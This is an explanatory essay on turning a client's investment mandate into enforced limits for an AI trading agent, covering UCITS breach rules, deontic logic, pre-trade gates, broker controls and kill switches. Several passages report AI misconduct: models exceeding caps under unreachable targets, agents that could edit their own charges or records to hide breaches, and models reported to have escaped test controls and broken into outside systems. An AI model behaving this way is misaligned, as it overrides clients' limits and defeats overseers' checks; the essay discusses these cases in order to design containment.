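In Europe, the fund's duties would come from the UCITS Directive, the EU law on investment funds for the general public. The 2009 text on EUR-Lex caps any one issuer at 5% of a fund. Member states may raise this to 10% if the holdings above 5% add up to no more than 40% of the fund. Under Article 57, a fund that exceeds a limit for reasons beyond its control must make correcting the excess a "priority objective for its sales transactions", with due regard to its investors' interests.

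Article 57 therefore doesn't require the agent to sell everything at once. If selling within the hour would push the price down by 4%, it would cost investors about €65,500. Selling over several days, at a cost of 0.5%, would reduce that to about €8,200. A forecast that the share will keep rising is a much weaker reason to wait, because any manager who liked a share could use it to postpone the sale indefinitely.

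Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, requires funds to report active breaches but not passive ones, which it gives them a reasonable period to correct (Ganado, *Reform of Circular CSSF 02/77 on NAV calculation errors and investment breaches*).

An agent can commit an active breach by doing nothing. In an example from CSSF guidance (2024), a fund may keep at most 20% of its assets on deposit with one bank. If a bond matures and the repayment takes the deposit over 20%, the breach is active because the fund could have predicted and avoided it.

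The fund also has some choice over how to repair a breach, so the agent can still optimise, but only among ways of ending the breach. In another of the regulator's examples, a fund buys 9% of its assets in one share and already has holdings of 8%, 8%, 9% and 9%. The five holdings total 43%, which is over the 40% ceiling. The fund may keep the new share and instead cut an 8% holding to 5%, which takes that holding out of the count and lowers the total to 35%.

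### A duty that starts with a breach

The duty to sell exists only because the fund is over its cap. In 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic handles such duties badly. Let $c$ mean that the fund is within its cap and $s$ mean that the agent sells the share today. Suppose the mandate forbids needless sales.

1. The fund ought to be within its cap: $\mathrm{O}c$.
2. It ought to be that if the fund is within its cap, the agent doesn't sell: $\mathrm{O}(c\to\neg s)$.
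3. If the fund is over its cap, the agent ought to sell: $\neg c\to\mathrm{O}s$.
4. The fund is over its cap: $\neg c$.

Lines 1 and 2 imply that the agent ought not to sell, while lines 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. Such conflicts are routine at a fund, but standard deontic logic rules out conflicting obligations, so it treats the four lines as contradictory. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a program that used this logic could derive an obligation to do anything.

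Rewriting line 3 as $\mathrm{O}(\neg c\to s)$ removes the contradiction but makes the line useless. In this logic, $\mathrm{O}c$ already implies $\mathrm{O}(\neg c\to q)$ for every $q$, so "if over the cap, buy more" would also be obligatory.

A common repair uses a conditional obligation $\mathrm{O}(q\mid p)$, which means that $q$ holds in the best of the situations where $p$ holds. There is no sale in the best situation within the cap, but there is one in the best situation over the cap. So $\mathrm{O}(\neg s\mid c)$ and $\mathrm{O}(s\mid\neg c)$ are both true, and they don't conflict because they apply to different situations.

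The repair has two weaknesses. Someone has to supply the ranking of situations, and the agent must treat only settled facts as given. If it also treated its own plans as given, it could plan a purchase that takes the fund to 12%, find that its duty at 12% is to sell, and conclude that buying and then selling follows the rules.

### When no order passes every limit

Now suppose the firm also forbids the agent to sell more than €0.5 million of any one share in a day, so that its orders don't depress the price. The agent needs to sell €1.64 million. Every order it could send today leaves at least one limit broken, and so does sending none, so the admissible set is empty. (An unreachable profit target doesn't have this effect, because an agent can miss a target without breaking a limit.)

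If the designer ranks the limits, the agent minimises its breach of the first and uses the next only to break ties. If the issuer cap ranks first, the agent sells €1.64 million and exceeds the daily sale limit by €1.14 million. If the sale limit ranks first, it sells €0.5 million and stays €1.14 million over the cap. Ranking law above mandate and mandate above firm policy, which seems natural, would make the agent sell the full €1.64 million today, even though Article 57 gives it time. A strict ranking also treats a one-euro breach of the higher limit as worse than any breach of the lower one, however large.

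Another method gives each limit a slack variable $\xi\ge 0$, which measures the excess, and replaces $x\le b$ with $x\le b+\xi$. The agent then looks for the smallest total breach. If it sells $s$ million euros, between 0.5 and 1.6375, its excess is $1.6375-s$ over the cap and $s-0.5$ over the sale limit. These always add up to 1.1375, so the agent fully respects whichever limit has the larger weight. If the designer squares the excesses and weights them equally, the agent minimises

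$$(1.6375-s)^2+(s-0.5)^2,$$

which gives $s=1.07$. It then exceeds both limits by €0.57 million.

Weights on breaches are hard to choose when limits have different units, such as euros over a cap and hours late with a report. Allowing slack in the limits can also let the agent accept a larger breach in exchange for more profit. To prevent this, the agent should first find the smallest possible breach and then maximise profit only among the actions that achieve it.

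A different approach is to compare each action with inaction. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, do this for agents that run business workflows, such as issuing an invoice and notifying the customer, and must recover when a step fails. Their program rejects an action if it would add a violation in any situation that fits the evidence. Applied to the fund, with $v_i$ for the excess over limit $i$, an action $a$ passes if

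$$v_i(a)\le v_i(\text{do nothing})\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The agent may then sell up to €0.5 million but may not buy one more share. A simpler gate that tested only the final holding would keep the agent in breach by rejecting the €0.5 million sale, because the fund would still be at 11.1% afterwards. The US Investment Company Act (text on OpenJurist) has a similar rule. A fund that qualified as diversified keeps that status when values change later, unless its own purchase at least partly caused the discrepancy.

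| Rule | Sale today | Share of fund afterwards | Excess over cap | Excess over sale limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer cap ranked first | €1.64 million | 10.0% | None | €1.14 million |
| Sale limit ranked first | €0.5 million | 11.1% | €1.14 million | None |
| Smallest squared excesses | €1.07 million | 10.6% | €0.57 million | €0.57 million |
| No added breach | €0 to €0.5 million | 11.1% to 11.6% | €1.14 to €1.64 million | None |

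Doing nothing always passes the last rule, so an agent could leave the fund at 11.6% indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues tested two language models behind the same check. The models reached a certified safe completion in 9 of 58 cases when they had only the evidence, and in 30 of 58 when a planner also recommended the next step. An agent that is checked for new breaches therefore also needs a separate duty to repair the old one. Zhu and colleagues also keep the earlier violation on record as a failure, so an agent can't erase a breach by not making it worse.

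An agent can reduce how often any of this arises by planning ahead. It stays within a set $K$ of situations from which it always has a permitted way to remain in $K$:

$$K=\{x:\text{ some permitted action in } x \text{ leads only to situations in } K\}.$$

Suppose the agent plans for a rise of up to 25% and can sell €0.5 million afterwards. The largest safe holding $h$, in millions, solves

$$1.25h-0.5=0.1\,(100+0.25h),$$

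so $h$ is about 8.57, and the agent should have stopped buying well before €9.5 million. The CSSF similarly wants checks before a trade to take account of settlement dates. In its example, a fund with 18% of its assets on deposit sells securities worth 5% to pay departing investors. The money arrives two days before the fund pays it out, which takes the deposit over 20%.

Planning ahead protects the fund only against the events in the plan. If a takeover bid raised the price by 60%, a holding of €8.57 million would become 13.0% of the fund. Only a holding of zero is safe against every possible rise, and each extra margin of safety means giving up some return.

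For the fund at 11.6%, the most sensible rule seems to be to avoid any new breach and repair the existing one as fast as the other limits allow. The agent would sell €0.5 million a day and finish on the fourth day if the price did not change, which fits Article 57 well.

### When the agent doesn't know what is permitted

An agent may also be unsure whether an action would break a limit. Suppose a mandate allows "investment-grade bonds", and one agency rates a bond investment grade while another rates it lower. The agent expects to gain €20,000 from the bond and thinks there is an 80% chance that the client would accept a single agency's rating. Further research on the issuer could make the agent more confident in the expected gain, but it wouldn't show what the client meant by "investment-grade".

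In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Their agent keeps a ledger of what it may do, for what purpose and until when, and only verified consent or withdrawal can change the ledger. The agent's guess that the client would agree doesn't count as consent. While authorisation is unknown, the agent isn't allowed to act, though it may be able to ask.

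They value a question by how much they expect the answer to improve later decisions, minus the cost of asking. In the bond example, suppose waiting for an answer reduces the gain to €18,000 and the question takes €500 worth of the client's time. Asking is then worth $0.8\times 18{,}000-500=13{,}900$ euros.

| Choice | Expected gain | Chance of an unauthorised trade |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | €0 | 0% |
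| Ask, and buy if the client agrees | €13,900 | 0% |
| Buy on the likeliest reading | €20,000 | 20% |
| Buy a similar bond that both agencies rate investment grade | €15,000 | 0% |

On the price view, buying on the most likely reading is better than asking when an unauthorised purchase does less than €30,500 of harm. The ledger rules out that comparison. The purchase in the last row is safe because it is permitted on either reading, and it is the best of the safe choices here. But asking would also settle the meaning for every later bond, which could easily be worth more than the €1,100 difference.

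The ledger rule seems too strict for small matters. Under the American test of authority, an agent may act on a reasonable belief about what its principal wants, and an assistant that asked about every unclear word would be useless. The belief is harder to defend when the purchase is large and the agent has a specific doubt that a phone call to the client would settle. If the unclear rule is a statute, the client can't settle the doubt, and the agent needs an answer from the firm's lawyers or the regulator.

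Refusing to act is a poor default after a passive breach. Tang and colleagues treat silence as always authorised, although they accept that a severe risk can rule it out. If the fund is at 11.6% and its mandate could mean a cap of either 10% or 12%, an agent that waits is acting as if the cap were 12%.

### Rescue agents with conflicting duties

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) simulated agents that may depart from a user's task on moral grounds. The agents are hand-written planning programs, not language models. Each one drives a rescue vehicle across a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five hazard zones. The user assigns it one victim to rescue before a deadline, and a norm forbids entering hazard zones. The agent may find other victims on the way.

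The researchers ran five agents on the same 1,000 random scenarios. The table gives the results when entering a hazard zone broke the norm but took no extra time.

| Agent | What it considers | Rescued the assigned victim | Entered hazard zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | The assigned task | 100% | Yes |
| Utilitarian | The task and other victims | 63.3% | Yes |
| Deontic | The task and the norm | 81.1% | No |
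| Utilitarian-deontic | The task, other victims and the norm | 50.7% | No |
| Dutiful | The same, but stops for others only if it can still rescue the assigned victim | 81.1% | No |

The Dutiful agent was more selective about detours than the utilitarian-deontic agent, yet it rescued more people overall (1.54 per scenario against 1.36). Its extra check is a form of planning ahead. A trading agent could use the same check by taking a new opportunity only if it can still finish today's €0.5 million sale.

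In a second version, each step into a hazard zone added five units of time. The Deontic agent then rescued the assigned victim in 81.3% of scenarios, compared with 72.6% for the Amoral agent. Obeying the norm helped in this version because the hazards were slow to cross. Without the delay, obeying it left 19% of the assigned victims unrescued.

Five random zones of 16 cells cover about 18% of the grid once we allow for overlaps, so most of the failures in that 19% may be cases where the assigned victim was inside a zone. If so, the agents could not both rescue the victim and obey the norm. Their design always put the norm first, and they had no way to ask the user.

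The experiment also provides little evidence about empty admissible sets. The Deontic agent would enter a hazard zone if no better move existed, but it did not do so in any run, which suggests that it always had a permitted move.

### Breaking a limit in an emergency

Many people would want the vehicle to enter a hazard zone to save a life. The equivalent question in finance is whether an agent may break a limit to prevent a larger loss. Suppose a war breaks out on a Sunday night. The agent calculates that selling stock-index futures before the stock market opens would save the client €3 million, but the mandate forbids derivatives.

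On the price view, the agent should sell the futures if the breach would cost less than €3 million. The client presumably banned derivatives to protect the money, and tonight keeping to the ban puts it at risk. On the boundary view, selling the futures is not an option, however large the loss, unless the limit already includes an exception. On the authority view, the agent should wake the client, who can lift the ban.

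Some philosophers think limits hold only up to a threshold, and that an agent may cross them to prevent a large enough disaster. Nozick left open whether his side constraints give way to catastrophe. A threshold doesn't help much if the agent uses its own forecast to decide whether the disaster is large enough, because the most extreme forecasts are the most likely to be exaggerated.

The law has a limited exception, which English courts call agency of necessity, for agents who can't reach their principal. In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), a strike delayed a shipment of tomatoes and the railway sold them before they rotted. The court held the railway liable because it could have contacted the owner first. An agent that can reach its client on Sunday night would be unable to rely on the exception for the same reason.

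It also matters whom the limit protects. The client can waive a ban on derivatives but not one on insider trading, which protects other investors.

Fund rules tend to leave exceptions to people. The UCITS Directive lets member states, rather than funds, set a higher issuer limit for index funds in exceptional market conditions. For funds outside the Directive, the CSSF lets the people who run them keep a position in passive breach if investors' interests justify it.

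Letting a person decide whether to break a limit can save money when most of the agent's alarms are false. Suppose an agent raises 100 alarms and 10 are real. Breaking the limit saves €3 million in a real emergency and loses €0.5 million in a false one. An agent that acts on every alarm saves €30 million and loses €45 million, a net loss of €15 million. A person who approves 80% of the real alarms and 10% of the false ones saves €24 million and loses €4.5 million, a net gain of €19.5 million.

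With the same approval rates, the agent does better acting alone if more than about 43% of its alarms are real. But emergencies are rare, so a firm would struggle to show that an agent had reached that level. People also approve bad exceptions, as JPMorgan's managers did when they raised a limit the bank had already broken.

The best objection to relying on a person is that markets can move faster than anyone can answer. The client can partly address this by authorising specific emergency actions in advance, such as cancelling open orders or selling futures worth up to half the portfolio. If no instruction covers the case and nobody answers, the agent should keep to the limit. This will sometimes cost a client €3 million in a night, and a client unwilling to take that risk can authorise the hedge in advance.

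## How a mandate becomes an enforced limit in a financial agent

Each term of a mandate, including any authorisation the client gives in advance, helps only if a program can apply it when nobody is awake. Clients write in ordinary language, but a gate needs a number or a list for each limit, and data to compare it with.

Suppose a client gives an agent $200,000 with this instruction: "Grow the money in large listed shares. Put no more than a tenth in any one company, don't borrow, and keep enough cash for my tax bill." The firm that runs the agent adds limits from the law and its own risk policy, and records who can change each limit.

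| Limit | Who can change it | What the gate tests | Data it reads | If an order fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth in any one company | Client | Holding, pending purchases and new order are at most 10% of the account | Positions, open orders, prices | Shrink it |
| No borrowing | Client | Cash covers the new order and all pending purchases | Cash, open orders | Shrink it |
| Cash for the tax bill | Client | Cash stays above a stated amount | None yet, as the client gave no amount | Ask the client |
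| Law on inside information | Legislature | The company isn't on the firm's restricted list | Compliance department's list | Refuse it |
| Firm's cap on one order | Risk department | The order is at most $15,000 | The order | Send it to the risk department |

The second column shows whom to ask about an exception. The client can raise the 10% cap, but nobody at the firm can approve a purchase on inside information, so the gate blocks it outright. The tax condition can't work yet because no program can test for "enough" cash. The agent could estimate the tax bill, but the client probably knows it.

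Even the phrase "any one company" needs interpretation. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has two classes of listed shares. A gate that counted each class separately would let the agent put 10% of the account into each, and so 20% into Alphabet. Someone has to work out what the client meant, even with a ready-made vocabulary such as Shajari's Trading Governance Profile.

### What "conservative" means in numbers

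*OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on managing a simulated $1 million in shares of large American companies. Its program turns one word from the client into fixed limits.

| Mandate | Most in one share | Most shares held | Minimum cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None stated |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | None stated |

To invest 90% of the money under the conservative limits, an agent has to hold at least 18 different shares. It could still choose the 18 most volatile shares in the index, which is unlikely to be what a cautious client wants. A firm that translates a mandate into limits this way should therefore show the client the numbers and explain what they don't cover.

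For longer descriptions such as "a cautious retiree", a language model sets the limits and outputs a level of confidence in its reading. If confidence is low or the description contradicts itself, the program flags the mandate and applies the balanced limits. This is reasonable in a test that has to run without a client, but in a real account it would double the cap on each share for a cautious client who had worded the description badly.

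Applying the stricter limit on every point can produce a portfolio that nobody wanted. For example, if a description could mean either "conservative" or "aggressive", the stricter limits allow at most 5% in each of at most ten shares, so at least half the money stays in cash. Asking the client is usually better than either default.

Once the limits were expressed as numbers, the models followed them well. Five models built 90 portfolios under the balanced mandate, and all 90 met both caps before the program corrected anything. In 24 of them, the largest holding was exactly 10%. But the program also capped each holding according to how easily the share trades, and the models had no direct access to that limit. The program had to cut holdings in 37 of the 90 portfolios.

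These portfolios all come from one decision date, and Cai and colleagues describe no return target that would have given the models a reason to exceed a cap. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the breaches that Ling and colleagues found when a target was unreachable. It suggests that a firm should tell its agent about every limit the gate applies, so that the agent doesn't keep planning portfolios the gate won't allow.

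### One order through the gate

The $200,000 account may hold at most $20,000 of one company. It already holds $14,000 of a share and has an unfilled order to buy $4,000 more. The agent now proposes to buy another $5,000. A well-built gate handles the order in six steps:

1. It reads the account's value, the holding and the open orders from the broker's records, and checks how old each figure is.
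2. It adds the holding, the pending purchase and the new order. The total is $23,000, or 11.5% of the account, so the full order fails.
3. It calculates how much the agent may still buy:

$$0.10\times 200{,}000-14{,}000-4{,}000=2{,}000.$$

4. It tests the other conditions and lets through the largest order that meets them all, here $2,000.
5. It reserves that $2,000 of room until the order fills or the agent cancels it.
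6. It records the order, the figures and their times, the version of each rule, and the reason for the cut.

A gate that left out the pending order would calculate $19,000, or 9.5%, and approve the full $5,000. Once both orders filled, the account would be at 11.5%, even though each order had passed its check.

The reservation in step 5 matters when several agents trade for one account. If two of them each ask to buy $2,000 in the same second and the gate reserves nothing, it will approve both orders, and the holding will reach $22,000.

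Pending sales need the opposite treatment. Suppose the unfilled order is a sale of $4,000 and the agent tries to buy $9,000. If the gate counts the sale as done, it calculates a total of $19,000 and approves the purchase. If the sale then doesn't fill, the account holds $23,000. A cautious gate counts purchases as soon as the agent sends them and counts sales only after they fill.

Old data can cause the same error. If the client's other shares have fallen since last night and the account is now worth $180,000, the limit is $18,000 and the agent cannot buy any more of the holding. A gate that still used last night's value would allow the $2,000 order, which would take the holding to 11.1% of the account.

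The agent's confidence in the share appears nowhere in the calculation.

### Orders that a gate can't safely shrink

Cutting a purchase from $5,000 to $2,000 gives the client a smaller amount of the same investment, but cutting one part of a combined order can produce a different investment. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example with put options. A put lets its buyer sell 100 shares at a fixed price, so its seller may have to buy the shares at that price.

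Suppose an agent sells a put with a strike price of $100, buys one with a strike price of $95, and receives a net $1 a share. If the shares become worthless, the agent has to buy them at $100 but can sell them at $95, for a net loss of $4 a share, or $400 on 100 shares. Without the second put, it would lose $99 a share, or $9,900. A gate that removed the second put to make the order smaller would therefore increase the possible loss to almost 25 times as much. The gate should reduce both puts equally or refuse the order.

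The gate also has to count shares the agent could be obliged to buy. A condition that adds up only shares and share orders would leave out a sold put. If the agent in the $200,000 account sold one put with a $100 strike price on the share it already owns, it could have to buy another $10,000 of that share. Counting this obligation in full brings the total to $28,000, or 14% of the account.

Selling a call, which obliges the seller to deliver shares at a fixed price, is riskier still. If the seller doesn't own the shares, the potential loss is unlimited because the share price has no upper limit. Capping the order's size doesn't change that. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that brokers calculate each order's maximum possible loss and reject any order for which it is unlimited or above the account's cap.

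### What the law makes brokers and trading firms check

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to stop an order before it enters the market if it exceeds a preset credit or capital threshold or looks like a mistake. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010) also requires them to block orders in securities that the broker or the customer may not trade. With limited exceptions, the checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". According to SEC staff guidance, surveillance personnel must also receive immediate reports of completed trades.

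A broker couldn't meet this rule by relying on checks that a customer's agent runs on itself. But the rule doesn't protect the client's 10% cap, because the client can easily afford another $5,000 of the share and the order would pass any sensible credit threshold. The firm that manages the account has to enforce the cap, but a client who connects their own agent to a retail broker may have to do it themselves.

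Firms can also weaken such controls by changing the thresholds. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, faults some firms for setting unreasonable capital thresholds for their trading desks and others for letting a trading venue set thresholds for them. FINRA expects firms to record why they adjust a threshold and to ensure that temporary adjustments revert. A temporary increase like the one JPMorgan's managers approved in January 2012 should therefore have an end date that the system enforces automatically.

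The corresponding EU text for firms that trade by algorithm is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6. Article 15, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires four checks before an order enters the market:

- a range of acceptable prices
- a maximum value for an order
- a maximum volume for an order
- a maximum number of messages to the exchange

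The firm must include all orders in these calculations as soon as it sends them. The same principle reduces the $5,000 order to $2,000. Under Article 15, the firm can override a block by its own controls only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it, so the trader or agent that wants the trade can't approve it alone.

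Both rules predate LLM agents, and neither depends on how a trader reached its decision. US bank supervisors have so far added little specific to agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk does not cover generative and agentic AI.

The Daily Record (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that supervisors want banks to show what limits an AI system's behaviour, how staff can shut it down, and who has the authority to intervene. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* adds that officials expect to rely on broad principles for now, because detailed guidance could soon be out of date. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that the authorities should assess whether their guidance is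 fit for the future.

### How retail brokers limit trading agents

Several retail brokers now let a customer's agent place orders directly. Robinhood, which has about 27 million funded customers, began with shares in May 2026 and later announced options trading by agents for all its US customers. Wang and Saxena examined 26 systems for trading options with language models: the 8 broker interfaces they found, 2 academic systems and 16 open-source projects.

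Of the 26 systems examined, 17 can execute an order without a mandatory human step, and 13 can incur an unlimited loss. Six of those 13 are broker interfaces. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit on each order outside the language model, and only 4 calculate the largest possible loss and enforce a cap on it.

The figure of 10 in 22 probably overstates how common such limits are. Wang and Saxena picked nine of the open-source projects for their variety of design, and these account for six of the ten. The other systems that can place orders include every broker interface they found and every open-source project they found with at least 20 stars on GitHub, and only 4 of these 15 systems have such a limit. The scores come from public documents, though, so a broker that enforces a limit without describing it would score as if it had none.

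Brokers restrict agents in different ways:

| Broker | Is human approval mandatory? | Can the agent sell options without cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | No, the customer can switch it off | No |
| Alpaca | No | No, the broker rejects such orders on every account |
| tastytrade | No, the agent can complete the confirmation itself | Yes, if the customer's account allows it |
| Interactive Brokers | Yes, for every order | Yes, if the customer's account allows it |

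Alpaca's customers have no confirmation step, but the brokerage rejects orders that could cause an unlimited loss. Interactive Brokers customers approve each order but could approve one that risks an unlimited loss, perhaps without noticing that a protective option is missing. Wang and Saxena observe that human approval limits how often an agent acts, not how much one order can lose. A firm could both require approval and block orders that risk an unlimited loss.

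Robinhood also keeps the agent in a separate account with spending limits, so the agent can't use the rest of the customer's money. But a customer can't tell from Robinhood's support article and the documentation of its order tool whether the agent may also sell options in that account. The article describes an agent that only buys options, while the tool's documentation also covers selling them against shares or cash already in the account. Selling a put against cash can leave the customer with 100 shares they never planned to own.

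None of the 26 systems verifies where its news comes from or checks its market data against a second source. The existing limits control the size or kind of an order, so an order based on false data can satisfy them all.

One of the best-protected projects reverses the usual design. A fixed program first selects the trades that meet every limit, and the language model can then only decline them. The project also sends both parts of a combined order together, so neither can go through alone. It trades only simulated money and had no stars on GitHub.

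### When an agent's order counts as the customer's

If an agent exceeds its mandate, someone has to bear any loss that results. In October 2026, several large American banks changed or clarified how they treat outside agents that log in to customers' accounts. Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* compares their terms. Citigroup doesn't let such agents log in or make transactions. Charles Schwab blocks agents that try to move clients' money, which happens 10 to 20 times a week.

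Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk. Its terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and it accepts no duty to monitor what agents do. JPMorgan Chase says it won't let outside agents act in customers' accounts, but under its terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does.

These terms leave the customer worse off than the $200,000 client. If that client's agent breaches the 10% cap, the client can complain to the firm that agreed to enforce it. Wells Fargo never agreed to enforce a customer's instruction to an agent to spend at most $500, so the customer may be bound by a $5,000 payment, a result that resembles apparent authority.

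The bank couldn't easily enforce the $500 limit on an agent that uses the customer's password. The bank's systems can't distinguish the agent from the customer, so they give it the same permissions and keep no separate record of it. The agent therefore needs its own identity before anyone else can give it narrower limits than the customer's.

An agent also needs permissions other than the customer's consent. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* points out that a customer may allow an agent into an account even though the bank's terms forbid it. On the authority view, neither the customer nor the bank can waive a limit that the other owns.

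The banks have a financial reason for caution as well as a safety one. According to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, American checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. By one estimate, paying 3% on such deposits would cost three large banks $47 billion a year. The article also reports that officials see a possible need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong.

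Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, tries to make the customer's limits visible to the other parties. The customer signs a digital mandate that states what the agent may buy, and the signature lets a seller or payment company check that nobody has altered it. If the mandate says "running shoes for under $100", a program can reject a $140 charge, but it can't as easily check whether the shoes are suitable for running. The signature proves what the customer agreed to, but someone still has to write terms that a program can test.

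Some agents pay without a bank. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes x402, a system from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets agents pay for online services in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually aim to be worth one dollar. An agent that controls its own wallet can pay as soon as it signs, with no broker to reject the payment, so the customer's limit has to be part of the wallet. Gong argues that the aim should be to widen the set of actions people can safely delegate, rather than to give the agent as much freedom as possible.

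### Keeping limits out of the agent's reach

A limit gives little protection if the agent can change it or approve its own exception. At tastytrade, the agent first submits a trial version of an order and receives a code, then uses the code within 60 seconds to place the real order. This procedure catches accidental changes to the order, but it can't stop an agent determined to make a bad trade, because the same agent performs both steps.

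Wang and Saxena recommend that the confirmation go through a channel the agent doesn't control, apply only to the exact order, and show the broker's calculation of the largest possible loss. In the worked order, the client's phone might show "Buy $5,000 instead of $2,000, which takes this share to 11.5% of your account". If the client agrees, the gate allows that one order and keeps the 10% cap for the next.

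Banks have begun to apply similar ideas to the agents they run themselves. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) attributes the change to worry about agents going rogue. In July 2026, OpenAI models had got round the controls on a test and broken into outside systems. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* lists the measures, all from unnamed sources:

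- Banks give agents fewer credentials and let them reach fewer systems.
- They limit how long an agent can keep working and how much it can do.
- They keep passwords and activity records where agents can't alter them.
- They record what an agent did and whether a person approved it.
- They test how to carry on if they have to shut an agent down.

None of these incidents affected a bank, and the sources don't cover how well the new controls work. Keeping the records away from the agent seems especially important for financial limits. Kerviel hid his positions with false entries, and an agent that could edit the gate's records could hide a breach the same way.

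Shutting an agent down safely takes more than cancelling its orders. RTS 6 requires a trading firm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once. In the $200,000 account, that would cancel the pending $4,000 purchase but leave the $14,000 holding. If the agent had sold one option and its order to buy another as protection was still unfilled, cancelling that order would leave the client exposed. A commentator in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* therefore recommends slowing an agent down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only as a last resort.

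A firm also has to check that its documented controls are switched on. Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document for recording how much an agent does alone, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and what contains it. Each statement has a test. For example, the statement about approval fails if the logs show people accepting everything by reflex, and the statement about controls fails if a named control is missing from the running system. One failed safety requirement blocks the whole document, no matter how well the agent performs on average.

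The document can also lapse when the firm changes the model, its tools or its credentials. That fits the evidence that a newer model may break more rules than the one it replaces. The proposal is a working draft without test results, so it is unclear whether firms could afford the tests for every agent they run.

### Where the three views lead to different designs

The worked order comes out differently on each view of what a limit is. Suppose the agent expects the share to gain 3%.

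| | Price | Boundary | Delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the firm builds | A charge of, say, 2% on any amount above the cap | A gate that lets through $2,000 | The same gate, with a way to ask the client |
| What happens to the other $3,000 | The agent buys it, because $90 of expected gain exceeds the $60 charge | The agent drops it | The agent may ask, and buys it only if the client agrees |
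| A product the mandate doesn't mention | Allowed at a price that reflects its risk | Depends on whether the gate allows or blocks by default | Blocked until the client grants it |

A designer can combine some of these views. Inside the cap, a charge that rises as the holding approaches 10% is compatible with all three. Above the cap, the firm has to choose between them, and it could reasonably choose differently for different limits. It could apply a charge for using its own risk budget and ask the client about anything in the client's mandate.

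Other parts of the design are needed however the firm interprets the cap. If the firm treats the cap as a price and its program ignores the pending order, the program calculates a holding of 9.5% and charges nothing. An agent that could edit its own charge would do best to set it to zero. A firm that treats limits as prices therefore still needs complete data, a record of each decision, and controls that the agent can't change.

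All three views also support a ban on options that could lose an unlimited amount. The client's mandate doesn't authorise them, and a gate can identify them exactly. On the price view, a $200,000 account can't cover an unlimited loss.
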